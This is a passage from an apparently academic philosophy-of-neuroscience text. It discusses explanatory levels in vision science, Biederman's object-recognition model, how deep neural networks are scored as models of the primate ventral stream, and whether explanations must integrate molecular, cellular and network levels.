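Shagrir and Bechtel agree with Egan that the computational level specifies a mathematical function, and with the mechanists that explaining how a system computes that function requires looking inside the system. They deny that the computational level is itself a sketch of the mechanism, because it doesn't describe any of the system's internal workings. It specifies precisely what the mechanism has to do and explains why doing that works in the animal's environment.

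Their main example is stereo vision. Marr wrote in the epilogue to *Vision*, "You cannot understand stereopsis simply by thinking about neurons." Suppose each eye sees four identical dots. There are 16 possible pairs of a left-eye dot and a right-eye dot, and only four are correct. Marr and Poggio proposed that the visual system follows two rules: each dot can have at most one partner, and depth must vary smoothly almost everywhere. These rules work because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time and most surfaces are fairly smooth. In a world of very spiky objects, the same neurons could do the same thing and get the depths wrong, and no description of the neurons alone would explain the difference.

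This is a strong reason to include the environment in an explanation of vision. Shagrir and Bechtel use it against Egan, arguing that she downplays the question of why a function is the right one. The criticism fits Egan's earlier papers better than her later definition, which mentions the system's normal environment.

They also think Marr relied too much on general knowledge about the physical world. Researchers often have to discover what information the environment offers. For example, an experiment with doorways of different widths found that people can see whether they need to turn sideways to get through. Studying the mechanism can also change what needs explaining. For instance, the discovery of the dorsal and ventral streams divided "seeing" into at least two abilities.

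### What would count against Biederman's model?

Suppose researchers found no separate brain areas for corners, axes of symmetry and filled regions. Weiskopf says this would refute JIM only if its layers had to match neural maps one to one. Povich allows a mechanism's parts to be scattered, so the model could survive on his view too.

It would be much worse for JIM if no brain activity, scattered or not, carried information about an object's volumes before the brain identified the object, or if disrupting such activity left recognition unharmed. Weiskopf would have to count either finding against the model, because he requires a stable pattern of organisation in the brain that represents the right information and has the right causes and effects. Weiskopf and Povich therefore disagree less about the evidence than about whether a scattered pattern counts as part of a mechanism.

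Some relevant evidence comes from a 2006 experiment, described by Povich, in which Kenneth Hayworth and Biederman showed people pairs of incomplete line drawings. A brain region usually responds less to the second of two pictures if it represents them as alike. In some pairs, each drawing had half the lines of every part of an object, and the second drawing had the half missing from the first. In other pairs, each drawing had half of the parts. The response in the lateral occipital complex, a region involved in object recognition, fell for the first kind of pair but not for the second. This suggests that the region represents an object's parts rather than its individual lines. The opposite result would have counted against Biederman's theory, though Weiskopf could have replied that the brain represents the parts elsewhere. The actual result doesn't show that the parts are geons, since the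 region could represent them in some other way.

Evidence about timing would test a narrower claim, JIM's account of how attributes are kept together. If neurons that respond to the same volume never fired in step, that account would be wrong, but Biederman's geons could still be right because the brain might keep track of them by another method.

On Egan's view, the finding would have to show that the visual system computes a different function, not just that its cells compute the same function in a different way. For example, two cups whose handles curve by slightly different amounts should have the same geon description. If every stage of the visual system distinguished them, it would not be computing that description.

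For Shagrir and Bechtel, some of the best evidence would come from outside the brain. Geons, the simple volumes in Biederman's model, are useful only if the objects people need to recognise differ in them, as cups and buckets do. Two people's faces have the same parts in nearly the same arrangement, so geons would do little to distinguish them. Neural findings can also change what needs to be explained. For example, silencing a face patch mainly impaired monkeys' detection of faces. If recognising faces is a partly separate ability, Biederman's model may explain how people tell a cup from a bucket without explaining how they tell one friend from another.

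## Do deep neural networks explain the visual system, and at which level?

Hummel and Biederman decided in advance what each layer of JIM would represent, and JIM could recognise only line drawings. The builders of a deep neural network choose how many layers it has and how they connect, but training determines what the units in each layer respond to. Such a network can label almost any photograph. Around 2013, vision scientists found that the units respond to images much as neurons in the ventral stream do, and many now regard these networks as the best available models of the stream. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether the networks explain how the stream works or only predict its responses.

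### Turning an image classifier into a model of the brain

Most of these models are convolutional networks, which descend from Hubel and Wiesel's account of simple and complex cells. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, traces them to 1980, when Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers of units modelled on the two kinds of cell. In a modern version, a filter (a small grid of weights) moves across the image and computes a weighted total at each position, like Marr and Hildreth's edge filter, but negative totals are set to zero. A second kind of unit then takes the largest output from a small neighbourhood, so it tolerates small shifts in position, as a complex cell does. Later layers repeat these steps on the outputs of earlier ones. The final layer has one unit for each category.

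The weights start out random. During training, the network receives labelled photographs, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts that weight slightly. In 2012 AlexNet, an eight-layer network, far outperformed earlier programs on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs to be sorted into 1,000 categories.

Nothing so far involves a brain. To make the network a model of the ventral stream, researchers assign a layer to each area, for instance an early layer to V1 and a late one to IT. They then show the same images to the network and to a monkey, and use some of these images to fit a linear map from the layer's units to each recorded neuron:

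predicted response = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₘuₘ

Each u is one unit's output for an image. The researchers find the weights, a₁ to aₘ, that best reproduce the neuron's responses to the fitting images, then use those same weights to predict its responses to new images.

### Explained variance and the noise ceiling

Researchers usually score a model's predictions by explained variance, the share of the variation in a neuron's responses that the predictions capture. In an invented example, a neuron responds to four new images with an average of 10 spikes.

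| New image | Recorded spikes | Predicted spikes | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 4 | 8 | 16 | 36 |
| Dog | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Car | 12 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| Face | 16 | 12 | 16 | 36 |
| Total | | | 40 | 80 |

The explained variance is 1 − 40/80 = 0.5, or 50 per cent. A model that predicted 10 spikes for every image would score zero. Some studies use the squared correlation between predictions and recordings instead, which is also 0.5 here.

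Even a perfect model would not score 100 per cent, because a neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next. Averaging over many showings reduces this noise but does not remove it. If noise, estimated from the repeated showings, makes up 20 per cent of the variance in the averages, the highest possible score, or noise ceiling, is 80 per cent. A model that scores 50 per cent then explains 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 per cent, of the explainable variance.

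Differences between animals suggest a lower ceiling. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, propose that a model needs to predict a monkey's neurons only as well as another monkey's neurons do, using the same kind of linear map. They put the correlation between model and neuron in IT at about 0.7 and, citing unpublished work, the correlation between animals at about 0.8. They conclude that the networks explain about 87 per cent of the variance they could be expected to explain. But dividing 0.7 by 0.8 and squaring gives only 77 per cent, so their figure is uncertain. Kar and DiCarlo add that the right ceiling depends on whether modellers want to represent one monkey in particular or a typical one.

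### Better recognition, better predictions

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, started with thousands of small networks with one to three layers. They drew about 2,000 at random, found a similar number by searching for networks that sorted objects well into eight categories, and about 1,900 more by searching for networks that predicted responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT) well. They tested all of them against recordings from 168 sites in IT.

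Networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those selected for recognition. The best of the networks selected for recognition predicted IT as well as the networks selected to predict it, but the latter did not recognise objects as well.

The researchers then built a larger network with four layers and trained it on objects and backgrounds that did not appear in the test images. Its top layer explained 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer explained 51.7 per cent in V4. The researchers used brain recordings only to fit the final map, not to train the network.

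Yamins and colleagues tested a hypothetical observer that knew every image's category but nothing else. It predicted IT responses less well than the network did, and explained almost none of the variance in V4. The network's success in predicting these areas therefore depends on its order of processing as well as its ability to name the objects.

They inferred that evolution or development had shaped IT for recognition and V4 to support IT. Much like the explanation of normalisation by efficiency, this explains why the areas respond as they do, and it has the same weakness. Training for recognition is enough to produce responses like V4's, but other kinds of training might be too. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters*, for instance, reports that networks trained only on brain scans predicted responses in several areas about as well as the best networks trained on visual tasks.

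### Images designed for chosen neurons

A good model should also make it possible to control neurons. *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) tested this in V4. The researchers used AlexNet's units to model each recording site, then had a computer repeatedly adjust an image's pixels to change the model's predicted response. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the data, reports that the recordings came from three monkeys.

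In one test, the researchers tried to drive a single site as hard as possible. The resulting images were synthetic patterns rather than pictures of objects, and they pushed sites beyond the levels that natural images had produced. In a harder test, the researchers tried to excite one site while keeping all the other recorded sites quiet, even where their receptive fields overlapped. The synthetic images did this much better than the best natural image, though not perfectly. Kar and DiCarlo report that control was better where the model had predicted responses to ordinary images more accurately, and that its predictions were worse for images very unlike those ordinary ones.

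One of the researchers told MIT News, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful." Craver valued explanations partly for the control they give over a system's internal parts, but in this experiment the researchers changed only the image. Their success is strong evidence that the model correctly predicts what V4 responds to, even for images very unlike ordinary photographs. It is much weaker evidence about how V4 produces those responses, because any model with the same outputs would have led them to the same images.

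Researchers can find images that control a neuron without having a model of it. Also in 2019, Carlos Ponce and colleagues showed monkeys computer-generated images, kept the ones that made an IT neuron fire most, and varied them over many rounds. The resulting images also drove neurons beyond their usual range, and the best image for a "face" neuron did not look like a typical face. Interventions inside the brain test a model's internal steps better, but Mehrer and colleagues' model-guided microstimulation gave only modest results.

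### Have the scores kept rising?

In 2023, Kar and DiCarlo estimated that the best models accounted for 50 to 60 per cent of the explainable variance in V4 and IT. Progress had slowed by then. For a few years, networks that did better on ImageNet also predicted IT better, but this trend ended around 2017. In *Brain hierarchy score* (2021), Nonaka, Majima and colleagues compared 29 networks with human brain activity and found that in networks better at recognition, the order of the layers matched the order of the brain's visual areas less closely.

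EPFL's *New preprint* (2025), a notice from a Swiss technical university, reports that as networks get larger, their match to behaviour keeps improving but their match to neurons levels off. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal scaling laws for task & data-optimized models of visual cortex*, extended this work to more than 600 models, eight datasets and four kinds of recording. They treat a brain model as a network plus a fitted map, and scale up each separately. A higher score may therefore come from a more powerful map, with no change in the network.

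The 2023 range has no single modern equivalent, because researchers now compare models on many tests. The main public platform for this is Brain-Score. Each of its benchmarks combines a set of recordings with a procedure for scoring predictions, and the benchmarks cover different brain areas, species and methods, according to BERG, a software tool that uses Brain-Score's models. A model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. For example, Cao and Yamins cite recordings from monkeys in which deep networks predict the responses of V1 neurons better than earlier hand-designed models do. But *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* reaches the opposite conclusion from brain scans of eight people.

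A good score may also reveal little about the model. In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), researchers compared models with scans of people watching videos, one layer and one visual area at a time, and very different models got similar scores. Each visual area resembles some areas more than others, so the researchers also tested whether a layer matched to an area had the same pattern of resemblances, as it should if the two truly correspond. The patterns were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them.

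Most benchmarks also use recordings from animals or people who are only looking at images. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues report in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* that networks match IT less well when a task demands recurrent processing. This fits the earlier finding that feedforward networks predict IT's late responses poorly.

### Type ii or type iii?

Knowing how the linear map works helps in weighing Kar and DiCarlo's conflicting statements about whether the leading networks reach type ii or type iii. A network consists of simplified neurons, as a type iii model should. But the linear map compares each real neuron with a weighted sum of many units, and no single unit has to respond like that sum.

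Suppose a layer in one network has two units, whose outputs are p and q. A second network has two units in the same place with outputs p + q and p − q. If a neuron in IT responds exactly as p does, the first network predicts it by giving its units weights of 1 and 0. The second network predicts it equally well with weights of ½ and ½:

½(p + q) + ½(p − q) = p

The same is true of any neuron that is a weighted sum of p and q. Yet if p responds only to faces and q only to cups, the first network has a face unit and the second doesn't. An ideal linear fit can't show which network has units like IT's neurons. Cao and Yamins recognise this problem, noting that remixing a set of V1-like edge filters can leave no edge filters, and that a linear map can misrepresent how many cells in an area prefer faces.

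Researchers fit the map separately for each area, so good scores in V4 and IT don't establish that the weights between the corresponding layers resemble the synapses between the two areas. In most networks, a single unit can excite some units and inhibit others, whereas real neurons generally do one or the other. Kar and DiCarlo describe networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units that learn just as well. These networks are closer to biology, but researchers would still have to compare their connections with those in a brain.

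The standard test also only predicts neurons from model units, not units from neurons. A layer may contain many units unlike any neuron in the brain, and the map can give them a weight of zero. Predicting the units from the neurons would reveal them. MIT's list of research that uses Brain-Score includes a 2026 paper by Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar on this kind of two-way comparison.

The mapping supports type ii at most, because it shows only that each module carries much of the same information as its corresponding area. Type iii remains a reasonable hypothesis about what such networks could become.

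Whether the modules are in the right order is a separate question. The standard finding, as Trepka and colleagues describe it, is that early layers predict V1 best and later layers predict V4 and IT best. Stacking layers does not guarantee this order. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, the layer that best fitted V4 was higher than the one that best fitted V1 in most of the trained networks. But the same layer fitted both areas best in networks trained on certain tasks, such as solving jigsaws, and in a network with random weights.

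### Replacing a layer with brain activity

The activity of a network layer and a brain area may vary in similar ways even if the two do different jobs. Sexton and Love therefore proposed a stricter test in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* (2022). If a layer corresponds to V4, the network should still give the right answer when its activity in that layer is replaced with activity from a monkey's V4. When the monkey sees a car, the network should output "car" without receiving any image.

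They used VGG-16, a network already trained to classify photographs. For each pair of brain area and network layer, they fitted a linear map from brain activity to the layer's units. They then used the map to feed the layer brain activity from images left out of the fitting. Two datasets came from human brain scans, and the third contained spikes from monkeys' V4 and IT. The monkeys' images did not fit the network's categories, so the researchers compared the network's output for each image with its output for the brain activity that image had caused.

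In all three datasets, every area, even human V1, worked best when connected to a late layer. When Sexton and Love analysed the monkey data in the standard way, they found the usual order, so the data were not odd.

Their explanation is that IT sends information about an object's category back to earlier areas. Most of V4's activity would still reflect simple features and dominate the standard scores, but a small part would carry the category. The timing in the monkeys was consistent with this. V4's overall firing initially helped to predict IT's later firing, but for information that could drive the network to the right output, IT initially helped to predict V4. These results only show which area's activity helps to predict the other's, so an experiment that blocked the feedback would be a better test.

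One objection is that early layers need fine detail that brain recordings don't provide. Sexton and Love reply that a claim of correspondence requires good data. They also found that VGG-16's later layers tended to remove noise added to earlier ones, and that early layers passed the test when the input came from an image instead of a brain. But the first reply also weakens their own conclusion, because if scans of V1 are too coarse to drive an early layer, the test can't show whether V1 corresponds to it. Their results are better evidence that early areas contain some category information than that early layers are poor models of those areas.

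### Mistakes that people don't make

Other objections concern differences between how networks and people behave. Both find many of the same pairs of objects hard to tell apart, and Kar and DiCarlo report that some networks were statistically indistinguishable from people by this measure, but the agreement was weaker for individual images. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that leading networks performed worse than people on noisy images. They also found that these networks relied more on texture than on shape. For example, the networks tended to classify a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant as an elephant.

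According to Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2022 that the networks' texture bias shows they do not explain how people categorise objects. Ordinary photographs can hide this difference between networks and people, because cats usually have both a cat's shape and a cat's fur. A network that uses fur and a person who uses shape will then give the same answers, so a benchmark made of such photographs will score them as alike. Bowers and colleagues also pointed to effects that networks seemed unlikely to reproduce, such as people's sensitivity to how an object's parts are arranged and some illusions that make people see contours that are not there.

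Kar and DiCarlo replied in 2023 that nobody had formally tested the leading models on these other effects, and that networks had repeatedly predicted things they weren't designed to predict. Networks and people also turned out to differ much less on adversarial images than early studies had suggested, though a gap remained. In these images, a tiny change to the pixels can make a network mistake a dog for a church, and people usually don't notice the change. With newer networks, researchers found equally small changes that strongly affected people's perception as well.

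Changing the training images can also help. Lindsay describes how training on images that kept objects' shapes but varied their textures reduced the networks' reliance on texture. Training on noisy images was less successful, because it helped only with the kind of noise used in training.

Colaço and colleagues say that findings like the texture bias count against particular models as answers to particular questions, not against deep networks in general. That is true, but it makes the general claim that deep networks explain vision very hard to refute. If researchers can respond to every failure with a new network, they must commit to one network and one assignment of layers to visual areas before an experiment can count against their claim. Brain-Score requires something like this commitment when researchers submit a model. Controlled tests that separate shape from texture would make its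 scores more informative.

### Could a weighted sum be part of a mechanism?

Cao and Yamins give the fullest argument that deep neural networks describe a mechanism. They start from Kaplan and Craver's 3M requirement, that a model must match a mechanism's parts and causal relations, and add two conditions to form 3M++.

The first is that the model must be a runnable abstraction. It may leave out any detail that the task doesn't require, but it must take new inputs of the kind the animal receives and produce the behaviour. A network meets this requirement even though it has no ion channels, while a chart with arrows from V1 to IT does not, because nobody can run it on a photograph. Running the model also guards against leaving out too much, since a model without some essential step will not produce the behaviour.

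The second condition concerns the map from model to brain. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so scientists already need a way to match one monkey's IT with another's. Cao and Yamins argue that researchers should match a model to a monkey in the same way. If predicting one monkey's neurons from another's takes a linear map, then a linear map is also right for the model. On this view, treating a neuron as a weighted sum of model units is no less mechanistic than treating it as a weighted sum of another monkey's neurons.

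These conditions exclude some very accurate models. A network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate anything that a deep network computes, but it has no stages to match with V1, V4 and IT. Similarly, a seven-layer network that reproduces the output of one cortical neuron from its inputs isn't a mechanistic model of that neuron, because its layers don't correspond to seven parts of the cell. A deep network can therefore be a mechanistic model of the ventral stream but only a curve-fitting tool for a single cell.

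If IT neurons differed between monkeys in just the way the two networks with units p and q differ, a general model of IT could be right only about what the whole population represents, not about individual neurons, and both networks would be equally good. But every monkey seems to have clusters of face cells, and Cao and Yamins accept that the correct map must therefore be somewhat stricter than a linear one. They leave its exact form to future recordings from many animals. A stricter map could favour one of the two networks and bring the comparison closer to type iii.

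Their case is weaker on causal relations. They conclude that the networks already meet the requirement in kind, though with imperfect accuracy. But matching V4 and then IT, each with its own fitted map, tests whether the model passes through similar states in a similar order, not whether V4's activity produces IT's activity as one layer produces the next. A direct test would silence part of V4 in a monkey and the matching part of the network, then compare the effects on IT. Kar and DiCarlo also call for such experiments.

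### Prediction without understanding

Some researchers think the networks give only predictive knowledge. Colaço and colleagues attribute this view to Uri Hasson and colleagues and to Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall, among others. It often goes with the complaint that nobody understands how the networks work, so using one to explain the brain would only explain one mystery by another.

Kar and DiCarlo reply that a network is hardly a black box, since researchers can inspect every unit and weight. They admit that it can still feel impossible to see how the network reaches a decision or when it will fail. But Hodgkin and Huxley's equations are not always intuitive either, and scientists value them. Craver and Kaplan go further and hold that a model can explain a system even if people barely understand the model.

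Colaço and colleagues, who include Craver, think it is a mistake to ask simply whether deep networks explain the visual system. They recommend five steps:

1. Define "explanation". Someone who requires an accurate account of causes will be harder to satisfy than someone who wants insight into a general principle.
2. Name the phenomenon. A network might help to explain object recognition and contribute nothing on how a rod responds to light.
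3. State which features of the model are supposed to be true of the brain. A modeller may claim that the brain has the network's sequence of stages without claiming that it learns by backpropagation.
4. Ask how much explanatory information the model carries, since a single model rarely gives a complete explanation.
5. If an explanation has to be intelligible, specify what people must understand, how well, and which people.

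The third step makes the dispute about type ii and type iii easier to settle. If modellers claim only that V4 and IT carry out successive stages of processing, both the linear map and Sexton and Love's challenge to it are relevant evidence. If they also claim that individual units or connections resemble those in the brain, they need other evidence, because the map cannot show this resemblance.

The fourth allows for partial success. A network can carry a good deal of information about how a series of simple operations separates cups from dogs, but very little about IT's late responses and none about which receptors pass the signals on. A single overall score would hide these differences.

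The fifth step distinguishes failing to understand the network from failing to understand how its units map onto neurons. Research on how trained networks work could make the network clearer, for instance by identifying what the units in each layer detect. It would not by itself clarify the mapping, because someone could know exactly what every unit in a layer does and still not know why a particular weighted sum of them should behave like a neuron in IT.

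## Must a complete account integrate all the levels?

Kar and DiCarlo hold that a thorough understanding should gradually incorporate every level in a model. They hope to close the gap between deep neural networks, which can recognise photographs but contain no receptors, and detailed synapse models, which contain receptors but can't recognise anything. This could mean building one model that runs from molecules to behaviour, like their type iv, or keeping several models that each cover a level or two and making sure they agree wherever they describe the same thing. People who argue for integration often don't say which they want, though a good argument for linking models may not justify merging them.

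### Predicting what a drug will do

The practical argument for integrating all the levels is that only a model that includes biophysics could predict how a drug or mutation alters perception. In most deep networks, a connection is just a number and nothing corresponds to an AMPA or NMDA receptor, so researchers can't use the network to work out which numbers a drug would change, or by how much. Kar and DiCarlo describe neural mechanisms as control knobs, and expect models with more knobs to help researchers find more possible treatments. They would add cellular parts even if this didn't make the model's existing predictions more accurate, because the parts would allow new experiments.

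A complete account has to include the receptor, but not in the same model as everything else. In the invented simple cell described earlier, a vertical bar adds 10 millivolts, which is 2 above the threshold, and produces 10 spikes a second. A separate model of the synapse might predict that a drug will weaken every input by 10 per cent. The bar would then add 9 millivolts, only 1 above the threshold, and the cell would fire 5 spikes a second. The model of the cell needs only the 10 per cent figure from the model of the synapse to predict this change, so it does not have to include the receptors.

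Passing a single number from one model to the other isn't always enough. NMDA receptors conduct current only when the cell's voltage is already raised, and that voltage depends on activity in the rest of the network. Blocking the receptors would therefore have different effects in different cells and at different times. To predict those effects, the two models would have to run together and exchange values at every step, which is close to having a single model. The unexpected results with the NMDA blocker memantine suggest that simpler predictions can be unreliable.

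One of the closest examples comes from outside vision. *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits* describes a simulation of part of a mouse's brain with over 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses. The simulation accurately predicted how the firing of different types of cell changes when a drug blocks receptors for noradrenaline, another transmitter, but it did not predict how the mouse would move. To predict a change in perception, a model would also need to include the steps from the activity of cells to a choice.

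Sometimes very few steps connect a molecular change to its effect on vision. Anyone who knows that serine shifts the absorption of the red cone pigment can predict, without a model of the cortex, that a man with the serine variant will need less red in a colour match. How many levels a prediction needs depends on the drug or mutation and on which aspect of vision it changes.

### Ruling out hypotheses at another level

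Another argument for integration is that findings at one level rule out hypotheses at another. Love agrees that higher and lower levels constrain each other, but adds that a higher-level account never completely determines what happens at the lower level.

Suppose we know only that a computer program sorts lists of numbers. This excludes most possible programs but leaves many methods of sorting. We can narrow them down by timing the program on lists of different lengths. When a list grows from 1,000 items to 2,000, a simple method called bubble sort takes about four times as long, while a faster one called quicksort typically takes a little over twice as long. We knew which methods to compare, and which test would distinguish them, because we knew what the program does.

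Lower-level findings can also constrain higher-level theories, once those theories have been proposed. Love gives the example of Hebbian learning, in which a synapse strengthens when the cells on both sides of it are active together. This requires a way to detect joint activity, and NMDA receptors are well suited to it because they respond only to glutamate from the first cell combined with a raised voltage in the second. The match makes the learning rule more credible and gives the receptor a role in a larger system.

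In vision science, findings at higher levels have constrained explanations at lower levels, and vice versa. People recognise objects in under 200 milliseconds, so any proposed mechanism of recognition that needs several seconds must be wrong, whatever it is made of. In the other direction, blocking GABA in V1 counted against one explanation of how cells there normalise their responses.

A modeller can use such a result without including the parts that produced it. The normalisation equation is better supported as a description of several possible circuits once we know that shunting inhibition can't account for all of them, but it still has no term for GABA. So the argument gives researchers a good reason to read one another's work, but only a weak reason to build a single model.

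Love expects integration to succeed more often between neighbouring levels, and remarks that a breakthrough in string theory is unlikely to affect cognitive neuroscience. His example of integration between neighbouring levels is the discovery of how cells make proteins, in which molecular biologists worked from the bottom up and biochemists from the top down until both arrived at RNA.

### One mechanism, many fields

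Craver's argument concerns neuroscience as a whole. Oppenheim and Putnam hoped to unify science by reducing each layer to the one below. In *Explaining the Brain*, Craver instead proposes a "mosaic" unity, in which many fields contribute constraints on the same multilevel mechanism without having to derive one field's theory from another's. His main example is spatial memory, where some researchers study how an animal finds its way, others how the hippocampus forms a map, and others the synapses and receptors that change as the animal learns.

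The research on images that take longer to recognise fits this description. It combined behavioural tests, recordings from IT, anatomy and a drug that silenced part of the prefrontal cortex, and each finding reduced the number of mechanisms that could explain the others.

Craver's view is a plausible account of how such research becomes unified. But the fields are unified by the mechanism they study, and they could describe it in many separate models. An explanation also doesn't need to cover every level to answer a question. For example, the experiments on late images explain why silencing the prefrontal cortex impairs recognition of some images more than others, although nobody knows which receptors the feedback acts on.

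Van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, sets a stricter minimum. To describe a neural mechanism of cognition, researchers must identify both the parts, such as neurons and synapses, and the algorithm, and show that these parts carry out the algorithm in the way the brain does. Finding that a region is necessary for a task only shows where and when to look, a stage that van Bree calls "premechanistic". Van Bree's test of success is whether we could alter the parts to produce one chosen output instead of another.

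This rules out some one-sided accounts, but it does not require every level of mechanism. The algorithm and the parts are two of Marr's ways of describing one system, and an account could identify the parts as neurons without describing their molecules. According to van Bree, researchers can reach an account of both the algorithm and the parts by starting with the biology and working up, starting with the cognitive ability and working down, or starting with competing algorithms and testing them against brain data.

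### Wiring and responses in one mouse

The most ambitious attempt to work up from the biology is MICrONS, a project that recorded neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped their connections. In 1979 Francis Crick gave the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons as an example of asking for the impossible, and this is almost exactly what MICrONS recorded and mapped.

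*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project did most of it. The mouse's excitatory neurons carried a protein that glows more brightly when a cell fires. Researchers recorded about 75,000 of these neurons in V1 and three higher visual areas while the mouse watched films and artificial patterns. They then worked around the clock for 12 days to cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, and spent six months photographing them with electron microscopes. Software traced the cells from slice to slice, producing a map of more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses.

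People still have to correct the tracing, particularly of axons, the thin output fibres. An excitatory axon can take 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 of these a week. By September 2024 proofreaders had corrected the axons of 1,433 neurons, less than 2 per cent of the roughly 84,000 that the software had separated in the main part of the volume.

Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the map to ask which neurons connect. They traced 148 neurons to 4,811 partners whose responses they also knew. They compared these partners with cells that had a dendrite within 5 micrometres of the axon but no synapse with it, and with cells in the same region that the axon never approached.

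To measure how similarly two neurons responded, the researchers used a "digital twin", a deep network trained to predict each neuron's response to any video. They ran it on 250 new clips and correlated the predicted responses. Connected neurons had the most similar responses, followed by those that came close without connecting, and then by the remaining cells. This held within V1, within the higher areas, and for connections in both directions between them. The recorded responses gave the same result as the twin's predictions.

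The twin also separates what a neuron responds to from where its receptive field lies, and the two turned out to matter at different scales:

| | Neurons prefer similar features | Receptive fields lie close together |
|---|---|---|
| Axon runs beside the dendrite for longer | yes | yes |
| More synapses for a given length of contact | yes | generally no |
| Larger synapses | yes | no |

An axon therefore tends to reach the right region of the visual map, and then forms synapses there with cells that share its preferences. Hubel and Wiesel's proposal for complex cells requires similarly selective connections, because a complex cell should receive input from simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions. But Ding and colleagues did not sort their neurons into simple and complex, so their findings match the proposal only loosely.

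The rule is real but weak. Across 6,608 connected pairs, the correlation between response similarity and synapse size was only 0.032, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation. Missed synapses probably make the preference for similar partners look smaller than it is, since some of the near misses may be connected. The data also all come from one animal.

The map also doesn't show whether similar neurons form synapses more readily or synapses make neurons respond alike. To look for a possible function of this wiring, Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network of 1,000 recurrent units to classify images. The network developed the same preference for connecting similar units, and removing those connections reduced its accuracy more than removing random ones of equal strength. This makes a function in the mouse more plausible, though nobody has cut the corresponding connections there.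 The mouse also wasn't doing a recognition task during the recordings. MICrONS links synapses to the responses of neurons, but other experiments are needed to link them to behaviour.

### What does cellular detail buy?

The Allen Institute in Seattle has built two simulations of mouse V1 that differ mainly in how they represent each cell. Its *About the model* explains that every neuron in one has a counterpart in the other with the same position, inputs and targets. In the detailed version, the neurons at the centre have branching dendrites divided into electrical compartments. In the simplified version, each neuron is a single point that adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires at a threshold. Both versions have 17 classes of cell and receive input from a simulated thalamus.

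This directly tests whether dendrites matter, because the wiring stays the same. Yazan Billeh and colleagues, who built the models, found that the two versions performed similarly when judged by their distributions of firing rates. But in an earlier model of layer 4 alone, with 45,000 neurons, a drastically simplified version did reasonably well on many measurements but had worse numerical agreement with experiments. The rules for which neurons connect proved critical in that model, and MICrONS can supply this kind of information.

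For many questions about firing rates, modeling dendrites in detail adds little once the wiring is right. The detail matters more for questions that a model with simplified dendrites cannot address, such as the effect of blocking a channel found only on distant branches.

Other projects have increased the range of data or the size of the simulation. Antolík, Cagnol and colleagues (2024), in *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex*, present a network of spiking neurons that satisfies many anatomical and functional constraints at once, as the first stage of a long programme. The largest simulation, described in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025), represents a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and reproduces the flow of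 ions through branching cells. It proves that computers can run a model of this size and detail, but it doesn't yet explain any visual ability, because the published demonstration shows a cortex at rest, with no visual input.

Kar and DiCarlo would start with networks that already recognise objects and add biological detail. The parts they list as missing include cortical layers, loops through the thalamus, cell types, dendrites, and synapses that change with use. Adding all of these at once would be very difficult, so researchers add one part and measure what it changes. The network CORnet-S, for example, includes recurrent connections and predicts brain recordings much better than its feedforward predecessors. Most other recurrent networks have so far been less successful.

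They expect more realistic anatomy to improve the models because form constrains function, but they admit that nobody knows which details are critical. The paired V1 simulations are a reason for caution, since a large change in the cells' form made little difference to their firing rates. Adding one part at a time reveals such cases.

### Taking one component apart

Mok and Love (2023), in *A multilevel account of hippocampal function in spatial and concept learning*, give an example of adding a level without rebuilding the whole model. They began with SUSTAIN, a model of category learning that groups similar examples into clusters and forms a new cluster when it makes a surprising mistake, such as classifying a bat as a bird. Earlier studies had linked the clusters to the hippocampus, but nobody had explained how a population of neurons could act as a cluster.

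The new version, SUSTAIN-d, replaces the clusters with many simple units, each tuned to a particular combination of features. When an item appears, the units tuned closest to it shift their tuning towards the item. These units then shift their tuning towards their average, much as birds in a flock adjust to one another.

In an invented example with one feature, size, three units prefer sizes 2, 4 and 9, and an object of size 5 appears. The two nearest units respond. If each moves halfway towards the object, their preferences become 3.5 and 4.5. If each then moves halfway towards their average, which is 4, they become 3.75 and 4.25. These two units began 2 apart and are now 0.5 apart, while the unit that prefers size 9 hasn't moved. After enough repetitions, the first two will respond almost identically and together function as a cluster.

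Mok and Love required their new model, SUSTAIN-d, to reproduce what the original explained. They tested it on six classic problems in which people sort eight items that vary in shape, colour and size. The order of difficulty was the same for the model as for people. Like the original, SUSTAIN-d typically formed two groups of units for the easiest problem and eight for the hardest. The results were the same with 50 units as with 3.2 million, which is Mok and Love's figure for the number of principal cells in the hippocampus.

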